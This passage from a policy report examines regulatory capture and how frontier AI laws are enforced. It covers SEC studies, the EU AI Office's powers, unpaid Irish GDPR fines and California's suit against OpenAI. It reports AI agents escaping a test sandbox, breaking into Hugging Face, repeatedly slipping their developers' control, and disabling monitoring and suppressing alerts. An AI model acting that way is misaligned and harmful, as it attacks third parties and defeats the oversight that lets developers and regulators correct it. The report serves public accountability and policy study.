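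The lobbying banks had a 12% higher risk of default than other banks, and their return on assets was almost 50% lower. This fits favouritism better than the explanation that lobbying gave regulators useful information about sound banks, which they were then right to leave alone. Lambert did not rule out that information played some part.

*Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?* (Gadinis 2009) compared how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, treated large and small brokers. It covered every SEC action against a broker in 1998, 2005, 2006 and the first four months of 2007, and counted a firm as big if its shares were listed on a stock exchange. The SEC can take a broker to court or bring the case before an administrative judge, who is less likely to ban people from the industry. For the same violation and similar harm to investors,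 big firms and their employees were more likely to avoid court. They were also less likely to be banned in the administrative cases, where 5% of big-firm defendants and 25% of small-firm defendants received permanent bans.

*Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers* (Gadinis, 2012) summarises the later article, which also found that 40% of actions against big brokers named only the company, compared with 10% for smaller firms. This may weaken deterrence among the people who make the decisions, because a company can absorb a fine that would ruin an employee.

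Large firms might have behaved better, since they can afford good compliance staff. Gadinis checked this by reading the cases in which managers had failed to supervise their subordinates, and found the facts at large and small firms almost indistinguishable. The measure of harm is less reliable, because it was the amount of profit the SEC made the defendant give up, which the SEC usually negotiates. If large firms also bargained that amount down, cases that look equally harmful would be worse at the large firms, and the true gap in treatment would be wider than it appears.

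### Officials who later join private firms

Gadinis suspected that some SEC officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at large firms or the law firms that represent them. Large brokers based in places where officials might want to work received lighter sanctions than large brokers elsewhere, and Gadinis treated this as tentative support for the suspicion. Movement between an agency and the industry it regulates is known as the revolving door.

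The prospect of a future job can also make officials enforce harder, because a law firm that defends clients against the SEC may want someone who has shown that they can win difficult cases. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (DeHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether such prospects make enforcement tougher or more lenient, using data on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

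The researchers scored each law firm by how many cases in the sample it had defended, then tested whether lawyers who went on to high-scoring firms had been tougher while at the SEC. Moving from the middle of the scale to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive. The result held after the researchers controlled for education and experience to allow for the possibility that better lawyers both win more and get better jobs. Enforcement was weaker on some measures among such lawyers based in Washington, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

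The study covers only cases in which the SEC filed a civil suit. It cannot detect a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by dropping an investigation or choosing an administrative case, because the SEC did not publish the names of the lawyers who worked on those matters. Gadinis found that the large firms' advantage lay partly in the choice between an administrative case and a civil suit, so both results can be true. Cox and Thomas concluded in *Revolving Elites* (2019) that the research on whether the revolving door has weakened the SEC is inconclusive.

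These findings suggest that large or politically active firms gain most before a case is filed, when officials decide whether to act and in which forum. Once officials have sued, the prospect of private work can make them more aggressive. Firms' advantage before filing is a problem for the frontier AI laws because only the Attorney General can seek the main penalties. If lobbying cut the chance of a sanction by as much as it did for banks, the 10% chance in the earlier example would fall to about 5.5%, and the highest expected penalty in California would fall from $100,000 to about $55,000. The industry gained more than this when legislators cut the maximum penalty by 90%.

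Career incentives may also differ between lawyers and technical staff. A state lawyer who sues a developer gains experience that many law firms would pay for. An expert on frontier models has fewer than a dozen large developers to work for, and the defendant may be one of them.

### Staff to oversee frontier AI in the United States

California's Department of Justice had expected to need a $2 million team of eight to handle the incident reports, before legislators sent them to another office. That team would have been much smaller than Maruca's unit of about 60 at the IRS, but the IRS unit had to cover the international deals of every large corporation, while the state would have had only a few developers to watch. Eight people who read every report would have come to know those companies well. Without that team, the Attorney General may have to build one after something has gone wrong.

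New York's office in the Department of Financial Services will have steadier funding, from the assessments on large developers that MultiState describes. Its power to write regulations also gives it a reason to keep technical staff between incidents. But the staff who understand the reports will work for a different agency from the lawyers who decide whether to sue. Hoory's team did both jobs until the case reached court.

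The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, is the closest thing the United States has to a technical agency for frontier models. It tests models with the developers' cooperation and has no power to fine the developers. Its evaluators could in principle help a state prove that a safeguard did not work, but the administration is unlikely to offer that help because it has told its lawyers to challenge state AI laws. The centre also depends on voluntary access to models, which it would risk losing by testifying against a developer.

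A state could hire outside lawyers and experts, as the IRS did. States have often used private law firms, including against the tobacco companies in the 1990s. But the IRS's $2.2 million contract was less than 0.01 percent of its $28.9 billion claim, while in California the same contract would cost more than twice the maximum penalty for a violation. An attorney general may still think a public finding is worth the money, but they would have to justify the expense to the legislators who control the budget.

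A frontier AI developer could raise the same objections as Microsoft. A firm or expert that understands frontier AI has probably worked for one of the developer's competitors, so the developer could fairly worry about its trade secrets and could also use the objection to delay the case. If a state won that argument in court, the industry could ask the legislature to restrict outside experts in later cases, and few voters would notice such a bill.

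Delay would harm a safety regulator more than it harmed the IRS. The IRS can still collect tax on profits from 2005, with interest. If a court found in 2035 that a developer had released a model in 2027 without the safeguards it promised, the state could collect a penalty, but by then people would have used the model for years and the developer would have replaced it.

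## The EU AI Office and the record of European technology fines

The European Commission has several advantages over an American state in a dispute with a frontier developer. Its AI Office employs technical staff and can demand access to a model, and the Commission can fine a company without first persuading a judge. These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, and by early December the Commission had publicly used only the power to ask questions. Earlier European fines on technology companies give some idea of what would happen if it went further.

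### Documents, access and withdrawal

Under *Article 91* on the European Commission's AI Act site, the Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation the act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible if the answer is misleading.

Refusing to answer a request for information is itself a breach of the EU AI Act. *Article 101*, on the European Commission's site, lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the act's rules, withholding or misstating information, ignoring a request to take measures, and denying access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap for withholding information or access, but the act itself sets the same cap for all four, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company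 with damaging documents therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding them. The IRS, by contrast, had to sue Microsoft to enforce its summons.

The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it, under rules set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It may ask for source code, model weights and the same access the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. When it appoints an expert, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the past 12 months. In Illinois the developer chooses the auditor, and the law does not mention access to the model. The European experts still have some reason to please developers, who may hire them later, but the company under evaluation does not decide who gets the next evaluation.

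*Article 93* on the European Commission's site lets the Commission respond to a problem by asking a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This resembles a consent order, but with a clearer rule on later changes. The Commission may reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, if the measures do not work, or if the risks from the model change significantly. By contrast, the FTC has spent years in court over whether it could reopen its settlement with Facebook.

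The regulation also partly addresses delay. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is a serious risk and the evidence at first sight points to a breach. A developer might challenge that power because the act's own articles on model providers do not mention interim measures, and Article 101 requires only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" from the Commission. A court would have to decide whether an emergency ban fits that description.

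Other rules make it harder for a rich company to slow a case down. A provider's reply to the Commission's preliminary findings cannot exceed 50 pages, though supporting evidence does not count. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and this period starts again whenever it sends a request for information or invites the provider to a formal dialogue, up to a total of ten years. Microsoft could put the IRS under time pressure by refusing to extend a deadline, but an AI developer could not do this to the Commission.

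Because most older models have until August 2027 to comply, Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models the act already covers and to document their reasons. Whether the act already covers a model may be disputed if the company has updated it many times.

### From dialogue to formal requests

Before August, the Commission relied on developers to give it access to new models voluntarily. The Decoder reported that talks with OpenAI about access were under way, while Anthropic's cooperation was proving more difficult. Anthropic has since reportedly offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model.

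The new powers did not change the European Commission's preference for technical compliance dialogues. The Commission wrote in its FAQ page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It expected to hold more of these dialogues and to use formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in Europe, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients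 in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Much of this first round concerned copyright, but in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had also received questions about safety. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine.

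Virkkunen also said that some providers had received no formal request for information because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them over the previous months. That may be sensible, since there is little point in formally asking for information a company has already given. But it also means that a company with good informal ties avoided a formal request, which makes a misleading answer punishable.

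Those ties did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic for long. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before they went public, according to a news report on Euronext, and both later handed over documents voluntarily.

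The AI Office found those documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

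The Commission's public language has been stronger than its actions. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No proceedings had opened by 6 December, about five months after the first incident.

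### Whether the act covers escapes from a test

The incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release. Lawyers told reporters in October that the Commission might therefore be unable to act on the escapes. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether the act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

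The Commission has at least three possible answers. People familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The breach would then be in the company's safety process rather than in the experiment. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Commission could argue begins once the agent reaches the open internet. The developers could reply that they never meant the agents to get there. Finally, if a model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, the company would find it harder to describe it as still in development.

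The question goes beyond these two cases, because developers use their most capable models internally before they sell them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of the act that would cover such use, along with the objections to them. One of the hardest objections to answer is based on the act's research exemption. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by explicitly requiring summaries of the risks from internal use.

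A court ruling that the act does not apply inside the laboratory would be worth far more to a developer than the fine in the case that produced it. But a developer whose case has bad facts may prefer to settle and raise the argument in a later one. The summer's escapes are among the worst facts a developer could choose for a first ruling.

### The code of practice

The act describes the duties of model providers in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the working groups that drafted the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society signed up to take part. The code's safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and report to the AI Office on each model's risks.

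Model providers also had separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that this gave the largest developers privileged access, while civil society groups were mostly limited to large online meetings and written comments. The companies that would have to follow the code had more chances than anyone else to say what it should require. This does not prove that they influenced it, and drafters had good reason to ask them whether a proposed test was workable.

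Industry complained as well. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend parts of the act for two years. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Complaints from both sides do not show that the drafters struck the right balance, since each side had reason to complain about whatever it did not get.

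*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signing the code benefits a company before anyone has checked what it does. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests and more detailed questions. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. That could encourage the kind of deference to company policies that Edelman found in employment cases. Both companies whose agents escaped this summer had signed the code.

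The code still leaves companies less freedom than the American frameworks do. Outside experts wrote it, and a company cannot change a commitment in it just by publishing a new version. Its weak point is verification. In November a group of think tanks, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on what providers report about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to check those reports, including how much computing power a company used and how a model scored in tests.

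### Staff

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 employees in six teams. The two most relevant to frontier developers are the compliance team, with 34 people, and the AI safety team, with 38. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

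The safety team has at least three people for each of the fewer than a dozen large frontier developers it watches. That is enough to read documents and hold regular talks, but the team would be short of staff if the office had to evaluate several models at once while defending a fine in court. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the developers of the most capable models.

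The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that about 40 would go to the compliance and safety units, and that the Commission has advertised them as contract positions. That would bring the two units to about 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph summarises, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also helped organise the letter to EU leaders, so it is not a neutral source, and no regulator has tested its estimate.

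The office can draw on people outside its staff. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, and Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, has become the office's chief scientific adviser. The office has also opened separate reporting channels for the public, for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and for companies that build on other firms' models. These channels may help it detect breaches that no developer would mention in a dialogue.

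### Irish fines that nobody has paid

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets regulators fine technology companies up to 4% of turnover. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU base normally leads the case. For Meta, TikTok and several others, that country is Ireland.

By April 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed just over €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. The regulator's *Fines* lists each fine with its status, and sorting the list by type of organisation shows which types pay.

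| | Large online platforms | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fines | 13 | 22 |
| Total amount | €4.03 billion | €3.3 million |
| Amount collected | €17.5 million | €2.6 million |
| Share collected | 0.4% | 80% |
| Fines paid | 2 | 19 |

Most of the second group, which includes government departments, universities, a bank and a credit union that paid €5,000, paid their fines. The platforms have paid two, €17 million by Meta and €450,000 by Twitter, and their other 11 fines are under appeal.

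Under Irish law, a fine from the Data Protection Commission does not become payable until a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect while an appeal continues. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported that the regulator attributed most of the unpaid cases to appeals. The oldest, a €225 million fine on WhatsApp, dates from August 2021 and was still under appeal in April 2026.

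Waiting is valuable even to a company that eventually loses. If a company can earn a return r on its money and pays a fine F after t years without interest, the cost in today's money is

F / (1 + r)^t

If a company earns 8% a year on its money, a €225 million fine paid after five years costs it about €153 million in present value, almost a third less. A rational company would appeal for that reason alone if its lawyers cost less than €72 million.

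The table does not prove that experience in litigation determines who appeals, since a credit union fined €5,000 has no reason to appeal and a company facing €1.2 billion does. But the amounts do not explain every choice. Meta paid a €17 million fine over its security measures, yet its subsidiary WhatsApp appealed against a fine of only €5.5 million over the legal basis on which it may use its customers' data, a question that affects the group's whole business. This looks like playing for rules, because the group paid the larger fine, which set no wider limit on it, and contested the smaller one, which did.

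### Appeals in Rome and Luxembourg

Courts can also overturn fines. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly over its use of personal data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled it in March 2026. A regulator that loses in this way has also used staff time on the case, and companies may resist its next case harder.

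The Irish and Italian cases are imperfect precedents for the AI Act, because national authorities imposed those fines and national courts hear the appeals. The Commission imposes AI Act fines, and companies must challenge them in the EU courts in Luxembourg. Under the EU treaties, an appeal there does not suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension. In competition cases, a company that appeals normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so it gains much less from delay than it would in Ireland.

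Appealing a fine is also riskier in Luxembourg, because Article 101 of the AI Act lets the EU's Court of Justice increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it. The EU courts have rarely increased fines in competition cases, so the risk is modest.

The EU courts are still slow to resolve appeals against Commission fines. Google appealed against a €2.4 billion competition fine from 2017 and lost in 2024, seven years after the fine. Intel received a €1.06 billion fine in 2009. The courts annulled it in 2022 and upheld the annulment in 2024, fifteen years after the fine.

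The Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened the case in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers. X has challenged the decision in court. Christoph notes that the Commission opened the case within months of the act's rules taking effect for the largest platforms, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

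If the Commission opened a case against an AI developer in January 2027 and the case moved at the pace of the one against X, a fine would come in early 2029. An appeal as long as Google's would end in 2036. Because of these delays, the interim measures and the power to restrict a model matter more for safety than the fine.

### Prospects for a first case

One reason for optimism is that the Commission is a single enforcer. Christoph points out that this avoids the fragmentation that has slowed the GDPR, which 27 national authorities enforce. The Commission also becomes a repeat player with its own experts, since it deals with the same few developers and can learn from each case in a way that an attorney general with one lawsuit cannot. Fines tied to turnover are also large enough to worry even the biggest developers.

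One drawback of centralising enforcement in the Commission is that it also conducts the EU's trade policy, so a foreign government that dislikes an AI decision can threaten the same institution over tariffs. An Irish regulator's independence gave it some protection from such threats. Soares reports that in July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the EU's Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". After the fine on X, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the country.

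So far the threats have not stopped the fines. Fortune (2026) described billions of euros in European penalties on large technology companies in the week before the AI Office's powers took effect. But pressure could affect the size of a fine, when the Commission announces it, or which cases the Commission never opens, and outsiders cannot observe any of these effects. The pressure may also be greater in AI, where nearly all the likely targets are American and the US government treats the industry as a strategic asset.

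The office's preference for dialogue raises a different doubt. Talks are quick and take few resources, and the August requests suggest that the office does use its formal powers when companies do not answer informal questions. The October requests are better evidence, because the office rejected documents that two leading developers had volunteered. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". Proceedings in December or January would fall within that period.

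If the Commission opens a case, it will probably end in binding commitments under Article 93 rather than a fine. The Commission would get changes to a company's testing within months and avoid a long appeal and a confrontation with Washington. The company would avoid a public finding of a breach. Christoph thinks the commitments procedure could become a powerful tool if the Commission uses it early and openly, but warns that accepting vague assurances would teach providers that it is weak.

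Such a deal would leave the research exemption unresolved. A developer could promise stronger barriers around its test environments without accepting that the act required them, and the next company whose agent escaped could raise the same defence. The Commission could reopen the case if the developer broke its promises, but those promises would not bind other companies. To establish that the act covers testing, the Commission would have to take a strong case to a decision and defend it in the EU courts, which may take most of a decade.

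## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, while the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the agents that had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Bonta is the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, but he sued under two much older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance.

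### From the escape to the complaint

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI ran them in an isolated environment and, to get an accurate result, switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models found a way out to the internet and apparently broke into Hugging Face because it might have held the answers to the test.

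The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's summary of the state's complaint, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), reports roughly 17,600 hostile actions. Hugging Face said the intruders reached five customer datasets.

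Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had got out.

Within weeks, on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a joint letter criticising it for not confirming that its test environment was isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* put the coalition at 15 states. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney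 General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed it the day after the subpoena, Headwaters Wire reports.

Bonta sued 47 days after the subpoena and 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The FTC took 16 months to reach a settlement with Facebook, though this is not a direct comparison because Bonta's timeline ends with the filing of a complaint.

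### Why SB 53 did not require a report

OpenAI had no duty to tell California about the attack. According to KQED, SB 53 requires a report only if an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The state agreed that the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho.

That exclusion may be narrower than it sounds. Like New York's law, SB 53 requires developers to report some deception by a model even if nobody is hurt, but not deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, so a state lawyer could have argued that the model's evasion of OpenAI's own controls was a different kind of behavior and had to be reported. But the lawyer would have had to show both deception and a higher risk of catastrophe, under wording that no court has interpreted.

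A later episode comes closer to meeting the definition. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If their behaviour amounted to deception and raised the risk enough, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it to the state.

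Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. In September he told Pho that leaving incidents like this one out of it had been a mistake.

OpenAI also changed its position. It had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request may have been sincere. It also had little downside for the company, since it was already under scrutiny and a stricter law would bind its competitors as well. OpenAI made the request in the second half of August, just before the legislature's session ended, so legislators had little time to act on it that year.

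### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in ordinary fraud cases. The state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but it does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any customer lost money.

Bonta's case rests heavily on OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI did not follow its own policies. The FTC used the same approach against Facebook, comparing the company's privacy promises with its conduct. Bonta also alleges that the testing itself was wrong because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and that its safeguards were not good enough to contain them, and he called the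 attack "entirely foreseeable".

A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. A court can order whoever causes one to abate it, meaning to remove the danger, and Bonta wants such an order. He argues that unsafe experiments with hacking models threaten anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

California governments have had mixed results with nuisance claims against whole industries. Cities and counties sued lead paint makers in 2000 and won a $1.15 billion order at trial, but an appeal court narrowed it and they settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021 a California judge rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI can argue that the July attack harmed one company and is over. Bonta responds that the attack was not isolated, citing other intrusions that include one into a foreign government's health database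 and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisance. Neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53. Bonta could still use SB 53 to support the case, because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition. OpenAI could answer that the legislature meant SB 53's own penalty to be the only penalty for breaching it.

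### Why an attorney general might prefer the older laws

Under SB 53, the state can seek only a civil penalty. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask courts to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, pay restitution, and give up profits from the practices he challenges. For a company that earns billions, an order to change its testing may matter more than any penalty SB 53 allows.

Suing under the older law also lets the state avoid an argument about which document counts. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it has used for years. But in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53. In a suit under SB 53, the company could argue that the law binds it only to the newer document. The distinction hardly matters under the Unfair Competition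 Law, which covers misleading promises wherever the company publishes them.

OpenAI also loses the defence in SB 53 that excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith. SB 53's bans on false statements cover only catastrophic risk and a large developer's compliance with its own framework. A claim that a test environment was secure might fall outside both subjects if the framework contained no commitment on test security.

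The state also benefits from having more experience with the Unfair Competition Law than it would have with a new statute. Bonta's office has brought cases under the law for years, against defendants as large as Hyundai and Kia, as the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* shows. Both its lawyers and the judges know the precedents. Eight state lawyers signed on to the OpenAI case.

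Another reason may be that the Justice Department, which joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, would find it harder to challenge a rule that applies to every business in California than one written for frontier AI.

This choice means that even if Bonta wins, developers still won't know how a court reads SB 53, including how specific a framework's promises must be before it can find that a company broke them. Companies that oppose AI laws could also cite the case as proof that ordinary consumer law is enough. It would be weak proof, because Bonta could act only after Hugging Face had been attacked and had disclosed it.

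### How $2,500 can exceed $1 million

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The state would need 400 violations to match the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, or 200 if the judge penalised both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. California courts have often counted far more violations than that.

*People v. Johnson & Johnson*, decided by a state appeal court in 2022, concerned misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and another 121,844 of California's law against false advertising, mostly by estimating how many times the company had circulated its misleading messages. At $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, the penalties came to almost $344 million. The appeal court reduced this to $302 million because the state had no evidence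 of what the company's staff had said in the conversations the judge had counted. It upheld the penalties for written material.

Judges have no fixed rule for counting violations. In a 1973 case over the sale of encyclopaedias, the California Supreme Court counted the people deceived instead of the false statements each of them heard. In other cases, judges have looked at the type of violation and how often the company repeated it. The table lists several possible counts for OpenAI and the highest penalty each would allow.

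| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged to the state | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each hostile action in the attack | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
| Each person misled, if there were a million in California | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

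Counting violations in the way most favourable to OpenAI gives a penalty below the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. The deception claim produces the largest count, and the figure of a million people is only an illustration.

The state would have to show how widely OpenAI's safety statements circulated and that they were likely to deceive their readers. Johnson & Johnson's material went to doctors and patients who were choosing an operation, but few people can have chosen ChatGPT because of how OpenAI described its test environments.

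In New Mexico's privacy case against Meta, the jury accepted that the company's statements had deceived everyone in the state, which led to a very large number of violations. That result is less likely in California, where the state's Supreme Court held in 2020 that a judge, not a jury, decides cases like the one against OpenAI. The statute also requires the judge to consider the defendant's assets and net worth. The penalty can therefore rise with the size of the company, as a European fine does, whereas SB 53's cap prevents its penalties from doing so.

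### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The state learned the higher number through an ordinary investigation, because SB 53 had not required a report of the attack that prompted the investigation.

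Bonta knows the total number of incidents but few of the details. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to describe the full set of incidents. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta complained again at a press conference about missing information on dozens of incidents.

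The gap between 80 and 27 does not prove that OpenAI hid anything serious. Some of the other incidents may have been trivial or come to light after the public count, and the two figures may use different definitions. But OpenAI calls its response to the attack "extensive and transparent", and it could support that description by publishing the list.

When Microsoft held back documents, the IRS spent years asking a court to enforce its summons. Bonta instead sued with the evidence he already had. Both sides must now exchange evidence under the supervision of a judge, who can penalise a party that refuses. OpenAI can still resist by arguing that details of its models and their failures are trade secrets or would help hackers, and the court may take months to rule on each objection.

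OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That claim has some support, because Anthropic has disclosed that its own models broke into other organisations' systems and California has not sued it. KQED reported that, as of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, though others may have had failures they did not disclose. If the companies that disclose failures are the ones that get sued, others will disclose less.

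However, part of Bonta's complaint is that OpenAI disclosed too little. An attorney general with limited staff also has to choose which cases to bring first, and can start with the strongest, as repeat players do. The July attack involved a named victim, hundreds of agents and a company that did not notice for days. Bonta's office says it is also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complies with California law.

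The argument that everyone has the problem could still help OpenAI in court, though not against the claim that the company misdescribed its own safeguards. A judge deciding whether the testing was "unfair" may ask what a responsible developer would have done, and the only developers to compare OpenAI with are its competitors. If the judge accepts their common practice as the measure, the industry will have set the legal standard, much as employers did in the cases that Edelman studied.

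### The Midas Project's allegations

SB 53 has led to a separate dispute over paperwork. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking the law at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

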